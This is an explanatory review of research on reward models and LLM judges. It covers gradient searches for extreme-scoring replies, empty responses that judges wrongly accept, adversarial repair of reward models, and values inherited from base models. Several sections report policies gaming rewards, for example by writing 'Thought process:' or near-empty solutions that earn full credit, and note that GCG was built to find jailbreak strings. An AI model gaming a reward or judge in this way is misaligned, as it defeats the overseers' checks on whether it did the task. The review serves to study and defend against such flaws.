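In 2025, Christian and colleagues searched for extreme responses with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find strings of text that get chatbots to comply with harmful requests. The method can raise or lower any number that a network computes from text, including a reward score.

The search starts with a placeholder reply, such as "x x x", and improves it one token at a time. In a three-token reply, each token could become any other token in the vocabulary, so there are about 768,000 possible swaps. Scoring every one of them at every step would be slow, so the method first estimates their effects. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient of the score shows how much the score would change if each of these numbers changed slightly. The estimated effect of a swap is

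change in score ≈ gradient · (embedding of new token − embedding of old token),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every position, and therefore an estimate for every swap. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on a related search problem, describes what comes next. The program picks positions at random, draws replacements from the tokens with the best estimates, and so builds a batch of candidates. It then computes the actual score of each candidate, keeps the best one and repeats the process. To find low-scoring replies, it favours swaps that reduce the score.

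The final reply may not be the highest-scoring one of its length. The estimate is accurate for tiny changes to an embedding, but a swap replaces the whole embedding, so a good swap can have a poor estimate and never enter the batch. The search can also get stuck when changing two tokens together would raise the score but changing either one alone would not. Christian and colleagues found that the original method tended to loop on very short replies, so they used a modified version. Even then, one of their searches ended at a three-token reply that scored 9.047, while another found one that scored 9.445 for the same question. A score found this way is therefore only a lower bound on the reward model's maximum.

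### Longer replies under one reward model

These searches used GRM-Gemma2-2B, the small reward model that ranks "LOVE" first among single tokens. The table gives the most extreme scores that Christian and colleagues report.

| Question | Replies | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever, in one word | one token (all scored) | 4.594 | −9.625 |
| Greatest thing ever, in one word | two or three tokens | 9.445 | −12.586 |
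| Best thing ever, in one word | two or three tokens | 8.297 | −12.383 |
| Worst thing ever, in one word | two or three tokens | 4.555 | −12.539 |
| Best thing ever | longer | 9.680 | −16.969 |
| Worst thing ever | longer | 7.672 | −15.961 |

Only scores for the same question are comparable. The first two rows use the same question, and the top score roughly doubles between them. The 9.680 in the fifth row is for a different question, so it doesn't show that longer replies can score higher still.

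The reply that scores 9.445 is two asterisks, the word "LIFE" and a full stop. It beats the best single token by 4.85 points, so the reward model predicts that people would choose it over that token 99 percent of the time. Some increase was likely because there are more three-token replies than single tokens. Even if the scores were normally distributed noise, going from one token to three would raise the top score from about 4.5 to about 8.3 standard deviations above the average.

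Asterisks recur in the highest-scoring replies. The reply that scores 9.047 is "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks, which scores 4.45 points more than the word alone. That difference is six times the gap between "LOVE" and "miracle". Asterisks also appear with "regret" and "despair" in the highest-scoring short replies about the worst thing ever. Chatbots put double asterisks around a word to make it bold, and the preference data probably contained many good answers with the key word in bold. However, "LIFE" has only the opening asterisks, so a chat window would show two stray symbols instead of bold text. The reward model seems to have learned to favour the symbols even when they produce no formatting.

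Emoji are also common in the high-scoring replies. The searches don't show how many points they contribute. Measuring that would require removing the emoji and scoring the replies again.

Replies that call the question subjective also score well, as "depends" did among single tokens. For "What is the worst thing ever?", a search that began with placeholders found a string that scored 7.523 and contained "Never measurable, debated" and "This famous response WINS!" The placeholders contained no hint of subjectivity, so the reward model's gradients must have led the search to it. The 7.672 in the table is weaker evidence, because that search began with sentences that already said there was no objective answer. Christian and colleagues suggest that the model may avoid negative statements even when the question calls for one.

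Many of the highest-scoring replies are also ungrammatical. The one that scores 9.680 ends with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" RLHF is unlikely to produce such a string, because the starting model would almost never write it. If ten of its words are each a thousand times less likely than the words of an ordinary answer, the whole string is 10^30 times less likely. With β = 1, it would have to score 69 points higher than the ordinary answer for RLHF to make the two equally likely. Putting a single word in bold doesn't require improbable words, and at the same β, RLHF would multiply the odds of "LOVE" with asterisks, relative to "LOVE" without them, by about 86. The preference for asterisks is therefore more likely to affect a chatbot than the stranger strings.

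The lowest-scoring long replies are jumbles of code fragments, regardless of the question. One search started with twelve of the top-scoring words, including "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder", and ended with code that scored −16.250. This fits the earlier evidence that a very low score often means the text is unacceptable as a reply, rather than that it names something bad.

### When the search fails

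A reward model can resist a gradient search and still be easy to exploit. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a math problem. It used gradient searches to find the tokens, up to 100 of them, that most raised the score of a flawed solution when added to it.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Skywork, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on a scale that ends at 1. The same tokens also raised scores on problems that the search hadn't used. With a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the search failed, and 100 added tokens lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44.

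Tiwari and colleagues then used process reward models as the only reward in reinforcement learning. Policies reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4 percent of the problems. The policy trained against the Skywork model learned to write elaborate but wrong reasoning, while the one trained against the Qwen model learned to write very little. The Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, and a nearly empty solution contains few steps that could be wrong. The gradient search had tested tokens added to flawed reasoning, so it was poorly suited to finding that leaving out the reasoning could earn a high score.

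### False positives in judge models

Near-empty answers are a problem for judge models too. When a policy trains on questions with known answers, developers often have a judge model compare each response with a reference answer and output yes or no, which gives a reward of 1 or 0. Many responses can therefore tie for the top score, and an empty response that wrongly gets a yes earns the same reward as a perfect one.

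*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a collapsed training run revealed that a judge model can mark a response correct when it contains no solution. Early in the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short. Many consisted only of a phrase that might begin a solution, such as "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked them correct. "Thought process:" eventually made up 94 percent of the outputs, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such judging errors.

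The researchers then tested a range of judge models on ten such responses, none of which answered a question. They used five question sets, from school arithmetic to general knowledge. The table shows each judge's average acceptance rate across all combinations of response and question set, and its rate for the worst combination.

| Judge model | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
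| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained as a judge) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added negative examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Larger models weren't reliably better. Among the Qwen2.5 models, false positives were rare at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model was still a poor judge because it often disagreed with GPT-4o about ordinary answers. Zhao and colleagues observed that the largest models sometimes solved the problem themselves and compared the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response they were supposed to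 grade. Asking the judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't consistently help.

To fix this, they trained a judge on examples of the failure. They took 20,000 questions from an existing dataset of 160,000 graded answers, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers because the first sentence usually just restates the problem or outlines a plan. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B on the original data and the new examples. The resulting judge rejected almost all of the ten test responses, including lone punctuation marks, which are quite unlike the sentences in its training data. It agreed with GPT-4o on 96 percent of ordinary answers.

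The last two rows of the table show the effect of each kind of data separately. Training on the original 160,000 examples had already lowered the average rate from 12.6 to 1.1 percent, with the same 96 percent agreement. The added sentences removed most of the remaining errors, which matters because a policy can concentrate on the one response that the judge still accepts. Training a judge isn't enough by itself, though, since General-Verifier accepted one of the ten responses to 87 percent of the questions in one set.

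### Which failures a policy finds

A false-positive rate describes the judge, but a policy can exploit a failure only if it produces the response in question. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in one number, which they call exposure:

expected false rewards per training step = responses per step × share of responses of this kind × false-positive rate

The training used 256 responses per step. If the judge accepts an empty response 90 percent of the time but the policy writes it only once in 10,000 tries, that response is rewarded about 0.02 times per step. A response that the judge accepts only 30 percent of the time is rewarded about 3 times per step if it makes up 4 percent of the policy's output.

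Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematical problems against seven judges. On its own, the policy produced only 19 samples out of 174,760 that matched any of the 14 kinds of response they were studying, and runs from this unmodified policy showed no exploitation within 300 steps. To test their prediction, they added these responses to the policy's earlier training data at different rates. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The response it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six.

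All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The algorithm compares each response with others to the same problem, so a wrongly accepted response stands out more when few others earn a reward.

The researchers also simulated repairs by blocking one kind of response with a rule. In two runs, they blocked the kind that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run. The policy exploited a different kind instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. So fixing a single failure may help little if the judge has others that the policy can find.

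Some newer judges accept far fewer empty responses. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 such responses on two Qwen models released in 2026. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 accepted each response on at most 1.5 percent of problems. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 also rejected nearly all of them, but it accepted a single opening brace on 85 percent of problems.

### Training reward models on their own failures

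Failures are harder to collect for reward models that give a numerical score. An empty answer to a mathematics question is plainly wrong, but someone has to decide whether a high-scoring response to an open-ended question is bad. Two studies from 2025 automated this decision in different ways.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning to write responses that the two reward models disagreed about, with the reward

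score from the target model − λ × score from the second model.

Both scores were on a common scale, and λ was between 8 and 12. The policy received this reward only if the target model scored the response above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and a much lower reward otherwise. The large λ matters because two reward models might both give a response a high score and differ only in how high. Giving the second model's score so much weight steers the policy towards responses that the second model scores very low. With equal weights, the success rate in one test fell from 93 to 16 percent.

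The method assumes that the second model is right when the two disagree. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in an artificial setting where a stronger reward model supplied the true quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among responses from the adversarial policy, where disagreement was much larger. They therefore kept only responses with unusually large disagreement.

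They tried the method on three leading reward models and had people compare the adversarial responses with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the adversarial response and the people preferred the ordinary one.

| Target reward model | Success rate of adversarial policy | Success rate of ordinary over-optimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
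| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

Each model had its own weaknesses. The 70-billion-parameter model could give high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model could do the same for answers without punctuation. The Skywork model, which was also in the single-token study, could give high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. An exhaustive search over single tokens could not have found this problem, because a one-token response can't repeat a whole prompt.

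To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one, labelled the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained the usual way. In the artificial setting, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF, and adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too alike.

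This approach can't find a failure that both reward models share. Shared failures are most likely when the models have a lot in common, as in the artificial setting, where they had the same base model and training data and differed only in the order of the examples.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) avoids the need for a second reward model by controlling which policy writes each response. One policy is trained on people's preferences and mostly writes good responses, while another is trained on the same preferences reversed and mostly writes bad ones. At each step, the method uses the reward model to choose among the policy's most likely next tokens. Steering the first policy towards low scores should produce good responses that are scored too low, and steering the second towards high scores should produce bad responses that are scored too high.

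The program has to score unfinished text, although scores for cut-off sentences are erratic. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this imperfect shortcut because trying every possible continuation would take too long. They used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check that the finished responses were still good or bad as intended. The method found more misjudged good responses than random edits or prompting a language model did, but it had no clear advantage in finding misjudged bad ones.

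They applied it to the 5 percent of training pairs that the reward model found easiest, then added the corrected examples to the training data and trained a new reward model. This enlarged the two datasets by about 10 percent, since each pair could yield a good response and a bad one. They then tested the new reward model on responses with padding, repetition, misspelled harmful words or harmful words in capitals. Its accuracy usually fell less than the original's, though it did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy dropped from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs. Policies trained against the new reward model gave somewhat less harmful responses and wrote about as fluently as before.

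### Extremes after a repair

Some response always has the highest score, so no repair to a reward model can remove extremes. A repair can only make the highest-scoring response better or make bad high-scoring responses harder to reach. If one attack fails after retraining, that is limited evidence of either improvement, because the new reward model was trained on examples of that same attack.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) therefore tested repaired reward models against several attacks. Each attack started with a pair of responses that the reward model ranked correctly and edited the worse one step by step until it outscored the better one or the search reached 512 steps. One attack used gradients to choose token swaps, another made simple changes such as misspellings and repeated words, and a third swapped in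 words that a language model rated plausible. The repaired reward model was trained on a mixture of altered responses, including gradient-based swaps and simple edits but not plausible-word swaps.

| Attack | Success before repair | Success after repair | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Simple edits | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
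| Plausible-word swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

The averages count a failed search as 512 steps. The repair helped most against the kinds of edits the model was trained on. Attacks using plausible words still succeeded almost every time, though they took more steps. These attacks are the most worrying for RLHF, because a policy is much more likely to write plausible words than the odd tokens chosen using gradients. Tamber and colleagues also show that a search with fewer steps can make a reward model look far more robust than it is.

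Even this partial repair improved RLHF. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a repaired reward model won 46 percent of comparisons with one trained against an ordinary reward model, lost 40 percent and tied the rest. That was under the stronger of two KL penalties, and the margin was smaller under the weaker one. The policies trained against repaired reward models also stayed closer to their starting model. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, made the comparisons, so the results may not match human preferences.

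*HARVE* (2026) repairs a reward model without retraining it by editing only the weights of the final layer, which turns the network's representation of the text into a score. The method compares good responses with flawed ones that exploit the reward model, finds the directions in which their representations differ, and removes the part of the weights that lies along those directions. Differences along those directions then no longer affect the score. In tests on eight reward models, this worked better than further training against such flaws and preserved the models' general accuracy. But the edit covers only the directions found in its examples, so a flaw that changes the representation in another way can still raise the score.

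Exhaustive token search could check any of these repairs with more certainty. Running it on the reward model before and after a repair would show exactly which one-token replies had left the top of the ranking and which had replaced them. For longer replies, researchers would still have to rely on non-exhaustive searches, preferably with several methods and starting points.

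## Values inherited from the base model

A reward model begins as a copy of its base model with a new final layer, so some of its preferences may come from the base model rather than from training on human choices. Two reward models suggested this in 2025. They had the same developer and preference data but different base models, and one ranked "LOVE" first while the other ranked "freedom" first. One pair of models and one question are weak evidence, however. In 2026, Christian and colleagues measured the contrast with more words and questions, looked for it in the base models, and trained their own reward models to see how long it lasts.

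### Agency and communion

The researchers measured values with two word lists that psychologists had compiled for studying how people write. One list covers the Big Two, agency and communion. Agency is about achieving one's own goals, with words such as "success", "freedom" and "ability". Communion is about relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Earlier researchers had used this distinction to show, for example, that recommendation letters describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. The other list covers five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

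The ten reward models from the 2025 study scored these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the greatest thing ever and half about the worst. Because the models scored whole words, the test could include words that a model's tokenizer splits into several tokens. For each model and question, Christian and colleagues ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each category.

On questions about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal suggests that the two families differ in values and not just in which words they accept as replies.

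The two families' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), so their ranks overlap a great deal. If the ranks were normally distributed, a rank drawn at random from the family with the better average would be better than one drawn from the other family about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

The top of the ranking matters most for RLHF, so Christian and colleagues also counted the agency and communion tokens among each model's ten highest-scoring tokens. They drew these ten from all the tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share.

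| Average per model | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communion tokens in the top ten | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency tokens in the top ten | 0 | 2.33 |
| Place of the communion tokens | 2.88 | 3.75 |
| Place of the agency tokens | none in the top ten | 6.67 |

Even the Llama-based models have more communion tokens than agency tokens in their top tens, and they rank the communion tokens higher. They favor agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. This fits the 2025 result that four of the six Llama-based models gave their highest score to a form of "love".

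The results for the moral foundations are less clear. When the question asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, and the difference for fairness was no longer significant. Apart from care, these results are therefore weak evidence of different values.

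Model size also confounds the comparison. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. With only ten models, however many questions each is asked, it is hard to separate the effect of the base model from that of size or developer.

### The same difference before preference training

If the reward models got the difference from their base models, the base models should show it too. Christian and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the base models of the original pair. For each of the 54 questions, they ranked the 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies by the log probability that each model gave to the noun as the start of its reply.

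The language models showed the same pattern as the reward models. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher as answers about the greatest thing, and the differences reversed for the worst thing. This was true of both the instruction-tuned versions, from which developers usually build reward models, and the versions that had only been pretrained. Common words generally have high probabilities, but that can't explain a difference that reverses with the question.

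The statistical test used 216 median ranks, one for each combination of question, word category and model, and treated them as independent. Many of the questions differ by only a word or two, so the very small p-values mostly show that the result doesn't depend on wording. They are weaker evidence about whether another list of nouns would give the same result.

### A reward model made from two language models

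Looking only at selected nouns can't show how large this difference is compared with all the others between Gemma and Llama, so Christian and colleagues turned the two language models into a reward model and ran an exhaustive token search on it.

The method uses the formula for the optimal policy in reverse. If we know the starting model and the policy, we can solve for the reward. Let p(y) be the first model's probability for a response and q(y) the second's. (These are Christian and colleagues' letters. The earlier formula used q for the starting model and p for the policy.) If the second model were the optimal policy that RLHF produced from the first, then

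q(y) = p(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = (1/β) × (log q(y) − log p(y)) + (1/β) × log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, and 1/β is a positive constant, so the order of the responses depends only on log q(y) − log p(y). (Christian and colleagues print β instead of 1/β, which doesn't affect the ranking.) This difference is an implicit reward, which two language models define without anyone training a reward model. It describes what a reward model would have to favour for RLHF to turn Gemma into Llama, although Llama did not come from Gemma.

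Rare tokens distort a ranking by log ratio. Suppose the first model gives an ordinary answer a probability of 0.05 and the second gives it 0.60. The log ratio is log 12, or 2.48. A junk token with a probability of 10^−12 under the first model and 10^−9 under the second has a log ratio of log 1,000, or 6.91. It ranks far above the ordinary answer, although neither model would produce it in a million replies. A vocabulary contains many thousands of such tokens, and they would fill both ends of the list because of tiny differences in their probabilities.

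Christian and colleagues solved this by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

mixture-weighted score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

| Token | p | q | log q − log p | Mixture-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.48 | 0.81 |
| Junk token | 10^−12 | 10^−9 | 6.91 | 0.0000000035 |

For the ordinary answer, the weighted score is ½ × 0.65 × 2.48 = 0.81. The junk token has a larger log ratio, but its score is close to zero because its average probability is about 5 × 10^−10. Swapping the two models changes the sign of every score and reverses the ranking. The weighted score measures which differences between the models would be visible in their replies. It is no longer the reward in the formula, and RLHF with it would not turn Gemma into Llama.

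The researchers tested whether the score could detect a known difference between two models. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the greatest thing with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience", "tradition" and "duty", then compared it with the original model using eight candidate scores. On questions held out from training, four of the scores ranked all ten words in the top ten. When the researchers changed the prompt format, the two best scores were the mixture-weighted score and one that weights the log ratio by the second model's probability alone. They preferred the mixture-weighted score because it is symmetric. The test was easy, since the fine-tuned model always answered with one of the ten words.

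When the first model is Gemma 2 2B and the second is Llama 3.2 3B, both instruction-tuned, "Freedom" scores highest of about 85,500 shared tokens, at 0.50. The two lowest are "Love", at −0.39, and the double asterisk that opens bold text, at −0.51. The researchers had not set the method to look for agency or communion, so this is good evidence that the contrast between them is among the largest differences in how the two models answer this question.

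Below first place, the list fits the contrast less well. It includes "That" and fragments such as "Un", "Cur" and "Lib", which presumably begin longer replies. "Friend" is sixth and "Har", presumably the start of "Harmony", is seventh, and both suggest communion. The scores also drop quickly, from 0.50 for "Freedom" to 0.07 for the fifth token, so the result rests mainly on two words.

Christian and colleagues compared each of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with each of three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). In all 21 comparisons, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and "Love" was among the two lowest-scoring tokens. The 21 results aren't independent, because they come from ten models in two families.

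The gap between the two words also tended to grow with model size, but the weighting could produce such growth without any change that a user would notice. With Llama 3.2 3B as the second model, the score for "Freedom" rises from 0.50 to 0.83 to 1.29 as the Gemma model gets larger. Llama's probability for the word is the same each time, so the increase must come from a fall in Gemma's. If Llama's probability is 0.3, for example, lowering Gemma's from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the score from 0.53 to 1.20, although Gemma almost never answers "Freedom" in either case. Larger models may simply put more of their probability on their most likely answer.

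### Training two base models on the same preferences

A difference found in both the base models and the reward models could still have separate causes, since developers may use different data or settings with different base models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings. They used a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They trained each model for two passes through its data. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of the model and used it to score every token in the vocabulary as a response to the question about the greatest thing ever.

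In training on the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next few as the models moved towards each other. Agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model's ranking, while communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model's ranking, "families" and "marriages" rose, while "accuracy" and "decision" fell. The ranks of the two categories settled about a third of the way through training, and the remaining gap lasted until the end. At 16 pairs per step, that point came after about 51,000 pairs, before the models had gone through the dataset once.

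The highest-scoring tokens of these models don't show the contrast between agency and communion. At the end of training, the Gemma-based model's top five were two forms of "Wonder", two of "sonder", and "Possibility". The Llama-based model's were "groot" (Dutch for "large"), "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination". "LOVE" therefore appeared only in the Llama-based model's top five, although the Gemma-based model is the one associated with communion. The inherited difference is a tendency across a list of words, and the few highest-scoring tokens can go against it.

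Across the finished models, the source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome it. The estimate is rough because they report one model for each combination of base model, source and amount of data, so the variation between runs is unknown. They also used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Training all the weights might remove more of the base model's influence with the same data.

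Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. The gap between the Qwen- and Llama-based models did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and may have widened. It also remained after training on 106,000 pairs from the other dataset. This is hard to explain if preference training just gradually removes a bias inherited from the base model. The base model may also affect what a reward model learns from the data, since networks that represent words differently can generalise differently from the same comparisons.

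The original models, GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, also kept a large gap, although their developer had trained them on more than 630,000 pairs. For most of the training, the models kept the base model's original output layer alongside the new one, and a regulariser, an extra term in the loss, penalized them for losing the ability to generate text. Because this term protects the base model's representations, it may well protect its values too, which weakens the evidence that the gap would survive any realistic amount of data. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a more targeted experiment, which would train the same models on the same pairs with and without the regulariser.

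Base models also affect how reward models score whole responses. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models rank them. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or from one in the same family, higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight, but it held among reward models with the same training data. Reward models also inherit abilities from their base models. Qwen models are good at mathematics, and two of the reward models that Malik and colleagues built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better on mathematics than the one they built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

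### Why preference data may leave values in place

Christian and colleagues attribute the persistence of these values to the amount of pretraining text, which exceeds preference data by many orders of magnitude. Another possibility is that the preference data contain little information about values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in language models rather than reward models. The researchers asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, throughout training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

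Training on two widely used preference datasets had little effect on the models' stances. The chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually took similar stances and differed in style, such as length or tone, so even a large number of such pairs would do little to change how a reward model ranks "love" and "freedom".

Bhatia and colleagues then created 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. They used these pairs for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The training strengthened a stance that the model already leaned towards and moved the model partway towards one that it didn't. This suggests that the number of pairs needed to remove an inherited value depends on how often the two responses in a pair differ in that value. The estimate of 100,000 pairs applies to general-purpose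 data, and a much smaller dataset that contrasted agency with communion might be enough.

They also found that supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the stances models had after pretraining, in directions that depended on the dataset. After training on conversations from WildChat, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. Training on the Alpaca dataset hardly changed that probability but raised the average probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. Developers build most reward models from base models that have already been fine-tuned this way, so some of what a reward model inherits may come from fine-tuning.

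### From reward models to policies

Christian and colleagues write that the bias leads to meaningful differences in the behaviour of language models, but they did not train a policy against any of these reward models. If a hypothetical reward model scored "love" half a point above "freedom" and β were 1, RLHF would multiply the odds of "love" by e^0.5, or 1.65. A policy that was equally likely to give either answer would then answer "love" 62 percent of the time, and one that started with odds of 4 to 1 for "love" would end with odds of 6.6 to 1.

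The second case may be common, because a policy and its reward model often have related base models. The same inherited preference then acts twice, through the starting model and through the reward. Developers have a practical reason to accept this, since Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch between the two can make RLHF work worse. They tested only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because mixing tokenizers is complicated. A direct comparison of Gemma-based and Llama-based rewards would have to deal with different tokenizers.

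A reward model's values may also have little effect on the trained model when the KL penalty is strong. Bhatia and colleagues trained reward models on their contrasting pairs and used them to train a small Llama model with RLHF. The Llama model's average probability of supporting immigration changed by at most 0.02, whichever side the data favoured. It changed more when they weakened the penalty.

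Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, did follow policies through training, using a different measure of values. Their test comes from research on politeness. Someone has baked a cake that deserves, say, two stars out of five and asks how it tasted, and the model picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". A formula from cognitive science explains the choice by three goals:

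probability of a reply ∝ exp(α × (w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression))

"Information" is how well the reply conveys the speaker's true opinion, "kindness" is how good it makes the listener feel, and "impression" is how well it presents the speaker as having a certain balance of honesty and kindness. The number α measures how consistently the model picks the best reply. Fitting the formula to a model's choices gives the three weights and the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information).

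Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, using RLHF and direct preference optimization, for a total of eight runs. The weights the models gave to information, kindness and impression changed most in the first quarter of training. Training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data led to more weight on kindness. But in every combination of dataset and method, the Qwen model gave more weight to information and less to impression than the Llama model. As in the experiments with Gemma and Llama reward models, training changed both models but did not remove the differences between them.

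The one exception was the balance that the speaker wants to project, which ended near 0.7 in all four RLHF runs. Under direct preference optimization, it approached 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. All the RLHF runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, one of the ten in the token study, so a shared reward may have pulled the policies together on this measure. The evidence for this is limited to one number and one pass through the data. Because the reward model never varied, the lasting differences between Qwen and Llama come from the policies' starting points. These differences show that a base model's values can survive RLHF, but not that such values reach a policy through the reward model.

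A later study, *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026), separated preferences that survive rewording from those that depend on a particular prompt. The researchers gave language models 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times directly and then in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through all its stages of training. From the end of pretraining to the end of training, the share of requests with a favourite answer that survived rewording rose from 9.8 to 12.6 percent, while the share with a favourite that disappeared with rewording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent.

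The totals could stay similar even if every favourite changed, so Vo and colleagues also compared the answers themselves before and after supervised fine-tuning. Among the favourites that held up best when the questions were reworded, 62 percent were already the pretrained model's top answer, compared with 21 percent among those that held up worst. This supports the idea that more robust preferences tend to come from pretraining, although a preference for naming the monarch butterfly is not a moral value, and Olmo's training didn't include RLHF against a reward model of the kind discussed here. The love and freedom contrast, which held across 54 questions, is robust in the same sense.

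### Inspection without an explicit reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves no reward model behind for anyone to search. It does leave an implicit reward, which is where the idea of making a reward model out of two language models comes from. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the score

weight × (log probability under the trained model − log probability under the starting model),

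where the weight plays the role of the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF. Anyone who has both models can rank every token by this score. The search is also cheap, since it needs only one pass through each language model.

However, the ranking would reflect only how DPO changed the starting model's probabilities, whereas an explicit reward model's scores also reflect what it inherited. Suppose that the starting model answers "love" 60 percent of the time and "freedom" 5 percent, and that DPO changes neither figure. Both words then have an implicit reward of zero, although the trained model clearly prefers "love". To find inherited values in a model trained with DPO, researchers have to examine the starting model's probabilities. If the developer hasn't released the starting model, researchers can't compute the implicit reward.

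Single tokens may also be a poorer guide to how an implicit reward treats other text. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models on the same data. The implicit ones were usually less accurate on ordinary test responses and on paraphrased or translated ones, but they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

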